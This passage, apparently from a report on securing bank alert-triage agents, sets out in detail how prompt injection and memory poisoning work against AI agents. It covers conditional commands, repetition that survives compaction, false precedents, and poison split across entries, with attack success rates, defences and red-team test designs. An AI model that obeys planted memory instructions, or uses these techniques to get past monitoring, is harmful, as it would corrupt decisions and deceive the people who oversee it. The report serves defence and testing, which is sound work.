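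*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) tested branch steering on agents that operate websites and other software. The attack succeeded in 90.5% of cases against an ordinary agent and in 87.8% against a version of CaMeL, which therefore offered almost no protection. The paper also proposes a defence called COBRA, which strictly limits in advance what each path may do, such as which destinations it may use. COBRA reduced the attack's success rate to zero and kept 97% of normal performance.

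COBRA would probably help less in alert triage. A harmful path on a website usually involves an unusual destination or value, but a wrongful closure looks like a proper one and differs only in whether the evidence is good. The earlier rule against closing an alert on the importer's evidence alone would still help, since the bank could require, for example, a register entry confirming who owns the sender.

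The labels can also be wrong. Suppose the program sets "explained" to 1 if the reader answers yes and to 0 otherwise. Both numbers come from the planner's trusted program, so a simple labelling system treats the result as trusted even though the letter determined it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this weakness formally, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss some cases. A bank that relies on such labels should test for this weakness before letting a "trusted" value close an alert.

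### The false closure that gets through

Suppose the agent's note contains only true statements. The importer received €48,000 and has an invoice for machine parts that matches the amount. It paid 91% of the money to two suppliers the next day, and none of the companies is on a sanctions list. The form is complete, the figures are correct, every passage supports its claim and the agent used only the tools it was allowed to use. But the note doesn't mention that one person runs both the sender and the main supplier, although the agent had retrieved the register entry that shows this.

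This closure passes every check described so far, because each one examines something the agent wrote or did. Removing evidence and running the model again also fails to detect the omission if the test only removes evidence that the model cited. The omission may be the model's mistake, or the importer may have caused it with a long letter about delivery dates.

The bank can reduce the problem by having code check certain facts for every alert, such as how old the sender is and whether the companies share a director. In this case, those checks would be enough to stop the closure. They cover only facts that somebody thought to include and that exist as structured data. The system could also show the analyst which documents the agent retrieved but didn't cite. The analyst might then notice the register entry, or miss it among forty irrelevant files.

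Another option is to give a second model the same evidence, without the first model's note, and ask it only for reasons to escalate. This makes it less likely to copy the omission, but it will also produce weak reasons to suspect honest customers. A bank should measure both effects on old cases before paying for the extra calls.

Torres and colleagues' results suggest how many suspicious alerts a well-checked system can still miss. Their full system escalated 75% of the alerts that deserved it, and 53% of its escalations were correct. A simple threshold rule caught 78%, but only 18% of its escalations were correct. If 100 alerts deserve escalation, the full system would catch 75, miss 25 and add about 67 false alarms, while the simple rule would catch 78 and add about 355 false alarms. The full system therefore saves a great deal of work. Torres and colleagues don't report how many of its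 misses came from omitted facts, and a bank can find out only by having someone read the original evidence along with the agent's note.

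## How errors are stored and reused

The analyst accepts the agent's recommendation, and the importer's alert closes as "cleared". The finding is wrong because one person runs both the company that sent the money and the supplier that received most of it. Over the following weeks, the bank's systems can copy the finding into six places, where it affects decisions that nobody connects with Monday's alert.

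### Six places for one mistake

| Where the finding goes | Who or what reads it next | How the bank corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Case note | The next analyst, and the agent at the importer's next alert | Add a dated correction that every search returns together with the old note |
| Customer risk rating | The program that sets how closely the bank watches the account | Recalculate the rating and recheck payments made under the lower one |
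| Exemption list | The alert system, which skips whatever is on the list | Remove the entry and rerun the monitoring for the period it covered |
| Agent memory | The agent, possibly in other customers' cases | Withdraw the entry and everything the agent derived from it |
| Training label | The program that trains the next scoring model | Change the label and retrain |
| Filed report | The authorities, and anyone they share it with | Send an amended or additional report |

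Correcting one copy of an error leaves the others unchanged. An analyst who corrects the case note may think the error is fixed, while the lower risk rating stays in force and the next scoring model trains on the old label.

The exemption list can do the most lasting damage. Banks keep such lists so that a harmless monthly payment doesn't raise the same alert every month. Once the importer's payments to its supplier are on the list, they raise no alerts, so nobody has a reason to review them and find the mistake. A lower risk rating has a similar but milder effect, because banks review low-risk customers less often.

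When the bank clears a customer, it usually files no report, but the clearance can still appear in a later report about someone else. Suppose the bank reports another customer who trades with the importer, and the draft describes the importer as a genuine business that the bank has already reviewed. An investigator may then decide not to investigate the importer. The bank can't withdraw the report. It can only send a correction, using a separate option on the US form, and the correction may not reach everyone who read the original.

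Copies of a finding also tend to omit its qualifications. For example, an analyst's "no concerns in the documents I saw" becomes "cleared" in a database field. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents' stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. A bank can limit this loss of context by storing the date, the evidence and the question the analyst was answering in the same record as the finding.

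### When a model learns from its own decisions

Contaminated training data can also come from the bank itself. Each quarter, the bank retrains the model using labels from its own closed and escalated alerts, and treats payments that raised no alert as normal.

Suppose 100 laundering cases of one type occur each quarter. The scoring model raises alerts on 80 of them, and triage escalates 60 and wrongly closes 20. The training table then contains 60 cases labelled "suspicious" and 40 recorded as normal, made up of the 20 wrong closures and the 20 that never raised an alert. If the bank measures the model against these labels, it gets:

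measured detection rate = 60 / 60 = 100%

true detection rate = 80 / 100 = 80%

At this bank, a case can be labelled "suspicious" only after an alert, so the measured detection rate will always be 100%, however many cases the model misses. The 20 wrongly closed alerts also count as false alarms, so a new model that stops flagging such cases will look like an improvement.

In the worst case, the new model learns the labels perfectly and raises alerts only on cases like the 60. If triage again closes a quarter of them by mistake, the numbers fall each quarter:

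60 × 0.75 = 45, then 45 × 0.75 ≈ 34

The real decline would probably be slower. If the 20 wrongly closed cases look just like the 60 escalated ones, the model can't separate them and may keep flagging both. The decline is fastest when the wrongly closed cases share a feature the model can detect, such as an industry or a branch.

The loop can also mislead analysts. The old clearance helps lower the retrained model's score for the importer. When the importer triggers another alert, an analyst may see the low score and mistake it for independent evidence that the clearance was correct.

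The bank can weaken the loop by recording how each label was produced. When an analyst closes a case on the agent's advice, the bank could mark the label "unconfirmed" and leave it out of training or give it less weight. Labels from investigators who never saw the score or the recommendation would get full weight. This leaves fewer examples to train on, and it does nothing about the cases that raised no alert. To find those, someone has to review cases chosen without regard to their scores.

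### How far one false memory reaches

Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of entries that they write in one session and retrieve in later ones. Suppose the triage agent has gained one, and after closing the importer's alert it saves a lesson that quick onward payments are normal for machinery importers. The agent handles 5,000 cases a month and retrieves this lesson in 2% of them:

5,000 × 0.02 = 100 decisions a month

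100 × 6 = 600 decisions in six months

If nobody notices the false lesson for six months, the bank has 600 cases to reopen, or about 100 if entries expire after one month. Many of those decisions would have been the same without the false lesson, but the bank can't tell which without reviewing each case.

Expiry works less well if the agent copies the lesson. Suppose 5% of the affected decisions produce a new entry that repeats it, and the agent retrieves each copy in 10 cases before that copy expires. The first 100 decisions produce 5 copies, which affect 50 more decisions, which affect another 25, and so on:

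100 / (1 − 0.05 × 10) = 200 decisions in total

If the agent retrieved each copy in 20 cases instead, every generation would affect another 100 decisions and the error would continue indefinitely. Lin and colleagues mention attacks that exploit this by using later memory updates to renew what the attacker planted. A simple remedy is to give each copied or derived entry the expiry date of its original.

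### Companies that plant memories

Some businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies in industries that included finance. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combined the summary request with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt promoted a financial blog as the source to use on cryptocurrency and finance.

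Microsoft found that every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. It counted attempts to alter an assistant's memory. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the number of altered memories is unknown. Microsoft also sells the security software that its post recommends for finding such links.

At a bank, the likely victim is an analyst who uses a general assistant for research. One click could make the assistant favour a particular site whenever it looks for news about a customer. Microsoft advises users to inspect their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. A bank could also switch off memory in assistants that staff use for casework, though this would make them somewhat less convenient.

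### Four ways into an agent's memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which agents write to memory. The agent may obey a direct instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing policy in its own instructions, such as saving anything useful. It may summarise a long session to save space, which developers call compaction. Or it may turn a completed task into a procedure for next time.

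The study then tested six classes of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, in 3,240 cases. The attacker could only place text in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that got the planted content into memory, and "used" is the share of stored entries that influenced a later session.

| Attack | How it works | OpenClaw: stored / used | Hermes: stored / used |
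|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Outside text tells the agent to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | The command takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Repetition | Outside text repeats a claim until compaction keeps it | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| Plausible false fact | A false statement fits the agent's policy on what to save | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
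| False precedent | An invented record describes a successful past task | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Harmful procedure | A task leads the agent to save a harmful step as part of a procedure | Not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Both agents ran on the same language model, so the differences come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves information more readily and copies its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Multiplying the two percentages for plausible false facts gives about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. A bank buying an agent should therefore ask when the agent writes to and reads from memory, as well as which model it uses.

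Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. Without retraining, the best one caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit signs but only 43% of those that didn't. The study used one model, and in many cases the hostile text was already labelled as outside data, so the rates could differ in a working system.

The importer's case most closely resembles the false precedent, except that no attacker wrote the false record. The agent created it by recording its own mistake as a success.

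### Split, dormant and plainly false memories

Checks before storage work best when a single entry is obviously harmful. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran ten language models as agents on 1,227 hand-checked cases. The agents gave the right answer 94% of the time with clean memories, and the attacker's answer 63% of the time with poisoned ones. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer most often (67%) and GPT-4o least often (55%), so a stronger model didn't necessarily help, though all ten are now fairly old.

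| Type of poison | No defence | Consistency check before storage | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 45% | 5% | 4% |
| A claim split over several entries | 52% | 23% | 12% |
| An entry that matters only in a certain situation | 77% | 28% | 14% |

In a bank, one note might record that the sender belongs to a larger group, another that the group is a long-standing customer, and a third that such customers need no ownership check. Each note looks harmless, so a check that examines them one at a time could pass all three. The combined defences, which also acted when the agent retrieved entries, cut the overall rate to 10.7% and barely reduced accuracy on clean cases.

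An entry may also be false without looking suspicious. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, had a language model write three short false exchanges for each of 120 questions, in ordinary conversational language and with no attempt to evade detection. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. The system's screening, which caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test, rejected none of the false entries. In one example, a user had 20 playlists and the false entry gave 15. No filter can catch that error from the entry alone, because it would need the correct number for comparison.

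The 1.2% figure makes the attack look more powerful than it would be against a whole bank, because every question in the test had three false entries written specifically for it. Someone who planted three entries about the importer would mostly affect the importer's own cases. The result is still a reasonable indication of the risk to those cases.

Genuine entries in an agent's memory can make planted false ones less effective. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested MINJA, a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user plants entries in a shared memory just by sending the agent queries. The success rates originally reported for MINJA were above 70% on most data sets. The retest tried to make a health records agent return the wrong patient's data. When the memory started empty, the attack worked 62% of the time with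 GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the attack worked about 7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and never with Llama. The rates rose to 38% and 27%, respectively, when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three.

That experiment used one pair of patients and one question, and its search compared letters rather than meanings. In Karunanidhi's test, the agent searched about 250 genuine exchanges for each question, but a false entry still ranked first every time because it reused the question's wording. A long customer file therefore helps only if the search finds the genuine entries, and a new customer's file may have none.

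### The dispute over provenance

If a filter can't recognise a false statement, the bank can still consider the statement's source. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether that works.

Karunanidhi's own memory system, Aegis, ranks entries by a weighted sum. Without its smaller terms, the formula is:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

*Similarity* measures how closely an entry matches the question. *Trust* is 0.7 for the system's internal entries and 0 for those from untrusted channels. An untrusted entry overtakes an internal one when its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the weights that Aegis originally shipped with, this margin was:

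0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the bonus for trusted entries barely changed accuracy, which was 0.317 with the bonus and 0.300 without it. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 0.475.

But the new weights also excluded accurate text. A further test had no false entries, and the entries containing the answers came from untrusted channels. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042 because none of those entries reached the model. Karunanidhi concludes that the bonus has no usable setting, because any weight large enough to stop an attacker who copies the question's wording will also exclude everything else from the same channel. The experiments tested only two settings, so the conclusion about the settings in between rests on the formula and on similarities measured in one system. The conclusion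 is more believable because it counts against Karunanidhi's own product.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, uses provenance differently. Singh's system keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as each possible owner of a supplier. Each new claim changes those probabilities according to its reliability, *r*:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

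The formula takes the smaller of the wording and source scores, so confident wording can't raise a claim's score above its source's score. This limit matters because false claims written in an authoritative tone scored 0.96 on wording alone.

When a fact has two possible values, each claim multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.6 this is 1.5, so enough repetitions will eventually outweigh any amount of trusted evidence. At r = 0.5 it is 1, and the claim changes nothing. At r = 0.2 it is 0.25, so repeating the claim lowers the odds of the value it supports. In Singh's simulations, fifty false claims from a source with a trust of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted claims, but they did so every time in simpler memories. The protection failed once trust in the source rose above about 0.55. By the same formula, a fact with three possible values would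 be less safe, because the break-even point falls to one third.

The two results don't really conflict, because the formulas do different jobs. Karunanidhi's formula selects which entries reach the model, and because it is a sum, a close match can make up for low trust. Singh's limits how far a claim can move an existing belief, and because it takes a minimum, nothing can make up for low trust. The tests also differed, in that Singh's began with trusted evidence, whereas Aegis did worst when the answer had arrived only through an untrusted channel.

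Both papers found that a system that discounts a source heavily enough to resist its false claims also loses much of the accurate information it provides. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy on contradictory evidence fell from 100% to 54%.

This is awkward for a bank, because customers supply much of the evidence about themselves. Singh's cap would suit facts that have an independent source, such as who owns a company. The importer could not then persuade the bank to disregard a register entry, although a genuine correction to an outdated entry would also take longer to be accepted. The cap is less suitable for the purpose of a payment, since the customer may be the only one who can explain it. The earlier rule against closing an alert on the importer's evidence alone is a better safeguard in that case.

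Karunanidhi proposes a quota as an alternative to the bonus, but nobody has tested it yet. For example, if the agent retrieves 15 entries, the system could reserve some places for the bank's own records and some for the customer's, so that neither group could crowd out the other.

Every version depends on correct trust labels. Singh assigned them by hand, and the attack succeeded every time a false claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's trust level. A similar problem arises when the triage agent summarises the importer's letter in a case note, because the importer's claim then appears in the bank's own records. The summary should keep the letter's trust level. If the bank labelled whole notes this way, though, nearly all of them would soon have low trust, since most contain something a customer supplied. It makes more sense to label each claim separately and let an analyst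 raise its level after checking an independent source.

### Controls from writing to action

A write gate is a check that an output must pass before the system stores it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested one against memories planted through emails and calendar invitations, using five memory designs and four language models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of the attacks changed what an agent later did. The strictest write policy cut the share stored to an average of 15% on three of the models, but only to 77% on a small Llama model. Adding a second check when the agent retrieved entries brought overall attack success below 12% on the three models and to about 20% on Llama. The attackers didn't know about the defence, so the figures are optimistic.

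A gate that uses a model to rate how far a memory entry can be trusted can be too strict or too lenient. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested such a gate with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, and 54 of those were attacks.

The bank's gate should therefore check things that an entry's wording can't change. Ordinary code can verify that an entry has a source and links to stored evidence, and that the agent has permission to write that kind of entry. For instance, the agent could save the fact that it read an invoice, but it would need a person's approval to save a new exemption or a lesson about all machinery importers.

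The bank can keep separate stores for different purposes. Entries about the importer stay in the importer's file, and general lessons go into a small collection that someone reviews. If conclusions are stored apart from evidence, the agent can look at the evidence again without seeing the old verdict. Entries can also have different expiry dates. A company's registration number may stay valid for years, but a lesson the agent inferred from one case should expire sooner.

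The history should be append-only, so that a correction adds a new entry and marks the old one as replaced. The bank can then reconstruct what the agent read on any day. The bank also needs decision lineage, a log of which entries the agent read and wrote for each decision. Without that log, the bank with the false lesson would have to review all 30,000 cases from the six months instead of the 600 in which the agent used the lesson.

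The system can limit how many memory entries the agent retrieves, since the health-record attack worked better with ten entries than with three. A lower limit also makes the agent more likely to miss a useful entry. When the agent acts, code can block it from using an old clearance as a reason for a new one. The agent may mention that the bank cleared a similar payment in March, but the form must cite current evidence.

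### What the controls cost

Almost all the text a memory defence handles is harmless, so the defence's drawbacks in normal use matter. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured these in September on five long conversations that contained no attacks. Each condition had three runs of 255 questions.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter before storage | 0% | Nothing |
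| Provenance check before storage | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that looks for suspicious messages before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model that judges each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reported that judging retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different language model to answer the questions in that condition.

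The zero for the provenance check means little because the conversations had no record of origin, so the check could never trigger. The check on retrieved memories did more harm than its accuracy shows. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for only 2. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only 3 times.

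That is tolerable for a chat assistant but might not be for a bank. At the same rate, the bank's agent would work without some of its memory in about 745 of 5,000 monthly cases, and a withheld entry could be the one that connects two companies. The bank could show the analyst what the check removed. Bhowmik suggests giving the checking model the question and the original message, which it lacked in the test, but hasn't tried this. The figures also leave out staff time, which is probably the largest cost of a gate that needs human approval.

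### Recovering from a stored error

Suppose an investigator spots the link between the sender and the supplier six months later. The bank then has to find and undo everything that followed from the false clearance.

Staff should first freeze the parts of the system that spread the error. The agent stops writing to memory and can no longer retrieve the false lesson, retraining pauses, and nobody adds new exemptions. Staff save a copy of the memory, logs and current models before changing anything, because deleting the lesson straight away would destroy the evidence of what it affected. The agent can keep working on unrelated cases, while analysts take over those similar to the importer's.

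The bank then uses the log to trace everything that descended from the false clearance and the lesson. It lists every decision that read them, every note, rating, exemption and label those decisions produced, and every later decision that read those outputs. It also traces backwards to find where the error came from and whether the same source produced others. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that build new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

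Restoring the whole memory to its state before the error is quicker, but the agent would also lose six months of good entries. Lin and colleagues also warn that a restored copy can conflict with a later request to erase data. If the old copy contains customer information that the bank has since had to delete, staff must delete it again. A full restoration makes most sense when the log is too incomplete to trace the error.

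Next, the bank decides the 600 cases again. At half an hour each, this takes 300 hours, compared with 50 if the lesson had expired after a month. The bank can rerun each case with and without the false lesson, as it would to test a suspect letter, and start with the cases where the recommendation changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, removing the poison corrected 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers, so this test should be a useful guide, but it will miss cases where a copy of the lesson is still in the file. The analysts should work from the original evidence, without seeing the old conclusion.

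The bank then has to apply the new decisions in all six places. Staff correct the notes and ratings, remove the exemptions and rerun the monitoring for the payments those exemptions covered. The data team changes the labels, retrains every scoring model that used them and compares each new model with the old one on similar customers. Before letting the agent write to memory again, the bank tests it on several cases that used to bring up the false lesson and checks that none still do.

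Finally, the bank files the report on the importer that it should have filed six months earlier, along with any others that the reopened cases require, and amends earlier filings that relied on the false clearance. Recovery work can introduce new errors, as at Metro Bank, whose review initially left out some alerts. Each of the 600 cases should therefore end up in exactly one group: confirmed, changed or still open. If the groups don't add up to 600, the bank has lost some of the cases it meant to reopen.

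## Human review, sampling and attack tests

The investigator linked the importer's sender to its supplier six months late. To find such errors sooner, a bank can have people check the agent's output, recheck a sample of closed alerts, and attack its own system under controlled conditions. All three methods depend on reviewers recognising a wrong output.

### How well people check AI output

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles document checking at a bank. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the reviewer had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

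Reviewers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen. Similarly, an analyst reading the triage agent's note can easily see that an invoice and a payment are both for €48,000, but will find it much harder to judge whether the invoice explains the payment.

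Some reviewers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank may see the same effect if its reviewers must write a reason for disagreeing with the agent but only click to agree. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no consistent difference. Reviewers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

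These reviewers were online workers, not trained analysts, so professionals might do better. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and an analyst who sees one bad recommendation in a hundred has less reason to stay alert.

Professionals also make this kind of mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each of the five answers already marked right or wrong, plus a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The correct score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the suggestion was too low, a regression estimate put teachers who believed it came from an AI 22% further from the correct score than those who believed it came from a colleague. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the suggestion was too high, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

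Wrongly closing an alert is arguably a lenient error, so this experiment doesn't imply that analysts will defer more to an AI than to a colleague when they close alerts. More worryingly, teachers who thought a colleague had set the low score still missed the correct score by 1.4 points on average, even with the marking in front of them, so any suggested answer seems to influence the reviewer.

People can also rely on AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers improved on an accurate algorithm by overruling it in a few cases, mainly where its reasons contradicted one another.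 Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. To judge its analysts, a bank therefore needs to know how often they were right to reject the agent's advice, not just how often they rejected it. This is easier to learn for loans than for alerts, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults.

### What helps reviewers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its answer. For alert triage, the analyst would read the payments and documents, record "close" or "escalate", and only then open the agent's note. This takes almost as long as working without the agent, so a bank could reserve it for the riskiest alerts and a random tenth of the rest. Comparing analysts' decisions before and after reading the note would also show how often it changes their minds, and in which direction.

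Access to the sources helps if it makes checking quick. The same research found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the register entry at the relevant line is therefore more useful than another paragraph of reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a medical study in which explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, which supports giving the hardest reviews to experienced investigators.

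However, more information isn't always better. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions made with an algorithm. Listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot but flawed reasoning easier to challenge, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by an Australian finance industry body. A bank should test its review screen on both kinds of error before relying on it.

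Asking the model to defend its answer is a poor substitute for checking the sources. In a study described by MIT Sloan, consultants challenged a language model's business advice, and the model responded with more forceful arguments for its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Warnings may make people slightly more likely to notice AI errors, though not necessarily to correct them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others.

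Planted errors are wrong recommendations that the bank deliberately mixes into the analysts' work. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* relays a consultant's advice to plant them and share the results with the team, but does not measure whether this makes people more careful. There is better evidence for using planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 of them to test two AI reviewers, which found only a small fraction. A one-sentence instruction to verify the work roughly doubled the number found.

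If the bank plants 60 false closures over a quarter and analysts catch 42, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 57% to 80%. The planted cases should include hard errors, such as an omitted register entry, because using only easy ones, such as swapped digits, would overstate the detection rate. The bank also has to remove the planted cases before they reach customer files or training labels.

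Even a careful reviewer cannot see some manipulation. Brauchler (2026), in *AI Security in Financial Services*, reports that when testing systems, the security company NCC Group commonly finds hidden instructions and screens that show the reviewer one action while the model performs another. The approval screen should therefore take its description of the action from the case system, not from the agent.

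### What a random sample can measure

Suppose the bank draws 299 closed alerts at random, has investigators rework them from the original evidence, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a result this good would be unlikely:

(1 − 0.01)^299 ≈ 0.0495

The sample therefore supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. When a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If investigators find one error, the bank needs a sample of 473 cases to support the same claim.

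This calculation assumes that the investigators recognise every error. If they catch only 31%, like Beck and colleagues' reviewers when the rules mattered, a clean sample of 299 supports only this limit:

0.01 / 0.31 ≈ 3.2%

Planted errors can tell the bank what number to use in place of 0.31. Without that number, careless reviewers make the system look safer.

Random sampling works much less well for deliberate manipulation, because a launderer needs only a few wrong outputs. Suppose 5 of the bank's 100,000 outputs in a year were manipulated, and it reviews a random 1%, or 1,000 outputs. The chance that the sample contains any of the five is:

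1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

To raise that chance to 95%, the bank would have to review about 45% of all outputs, which would take about 22,500 hours at half an hour each. From the sample of 1,000, the bank could still truthfully report a very low overall error rate, because five manipulated outputs in 100,000 hardly change that rate.

The bank will do better if it selects cases by their consequences and by the source of the evidence. Suppose 2,000 of the outputs closed high-value alerts mainly on the customer's own documents, and three of the five manipulated outputs are among them. The bank spends 300 of its 1,000 reviews on a random sample of everything and 700 on this group. The chance that the 700 include at least one of the three is:

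1 − (1 − 700/2,000)^3 ≈ 73%

The same number of reviews now gives a 73% chance instead of 5%, and the 300 random cases are still enough to test for a 1% error rate. The figure of three out of five is invented. The method fails if the attacker works outside the chosen group, so the bank should change the selection rules from time to time and keep them secret from most staff. It can't use the selected cases to estimate the overall error rate, because it chose them for being risky.

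Reviewers can select cases by source only if the system keeps suitable logs. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the identity, origin, age and rank of every document that a search returns. Reviewers could then pull every case that relied on a recently changed document, or on one that keeps appearing in searches about unrelated customers.

### An attack test for the triage agent

A bank needs to know how well its controls work against attacks before a real one happens. In an attack test, staff or outside specialists plant false material in a copy of the system that uses invented customers and has no connection to real accounts or reporting. Each attacked case needs an otherwise identical case without the planted material, because if the agent wrongly closes both, the attack didn't cause the error.

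| Stage | What the testers plant | When the attack succeeds | Normal cases to run beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A forged invoice, or a payment reference containing a harmless test instruction | The agent receives the material with no warning or restriction | Genuine invoices and references, including ones with unusual names |
| Out-of-scope data | A company extract in an untested language, or an account with missing payments | The system decides the case when it should abstain | Ordinary alerts from every large customer group |
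| Induced error | A misleading letter in a case that clearly deserves escalation | The case system records the alert as closed | The same case without the letter, and honest customers with similar payments |
| Persistence | A false finding in a closed case | A later decision changes because of it | True findings and corrections that later cases need |

Testers should measure each stage separately and then run complete attacks, because a control may work better or worse with the others than its separate test suggests. In the complete runs, analysts should review the agent's notes without knowing which cases are attacks.

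The testers also have to decide beforehand how to count abstentions, where a check refers a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested automated checks on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. One AI judge referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a person. Switching between counting such referrals as catches and as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. A bank can avoid this choice by following each referred case until an analyst decides it.

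The test attacker must be able to adapt, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The bank should tell its testers how the controls work, show them which attempts failed and let them try again. It should report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, since a launderer with many accounts can make more failed attempts than one with a single account. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the attacker also try to forge origin labels and to persuade the person who approves actions.

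AI can help testers write attacks, but it can also narrow the range of attacks they try. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that AI suggestions helped participants who couldn't think of an attack, but could anchor those who already had an idea to the forms the AI proposed. Participants rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical risk with AI help, compared with 14% without it. Some testers should therefore work unaided, and the bank should score an attack by what happened in the case system.

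*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output check written in ordinary code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for such checks where code can recognise the harmful output, but a wrongful closure contains no forbidden text for them to detect. The 3/*n* rule also can't be used to guarantee that at most 0.02% of future attacks will succeed, because a future attacker won't choose methods at random from the same collection.

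### Reporting the costs with the attack success

The bank has to report attack success together with false alarms and the loss of normal performance, because an agent that escalates every alert would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences with high rejection rates can fail badly on harmless text, because they react to certain words, topics or positions in the text instead of malicious intent. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports more of the necessary figures for its own defence, which needlessly checked or filtered 5.7% of harmless passages and kept 94.3% of normal task performance.

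Here is an invented example of how a single figure misleads. Each month 1,000 alerts deserve escalation, and attackers have manipulated 10 of them. The agent wrongly closes 6 of those 10. It escalates 75% of the other 990. A new filter cuts the wrongly closed attacks from 6 to 1, but it also withholds useful text, so that the agent escalates only 65% of the rest:

attacks stopped = 6 − 1 = 5

other suspicious cases newly missed = 990 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 99

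A report that gave only the attack success rate would show a fall from 60% to 10%. The bank might still want the filter if those five cases were serious enough, but it should make that choice knowingly.

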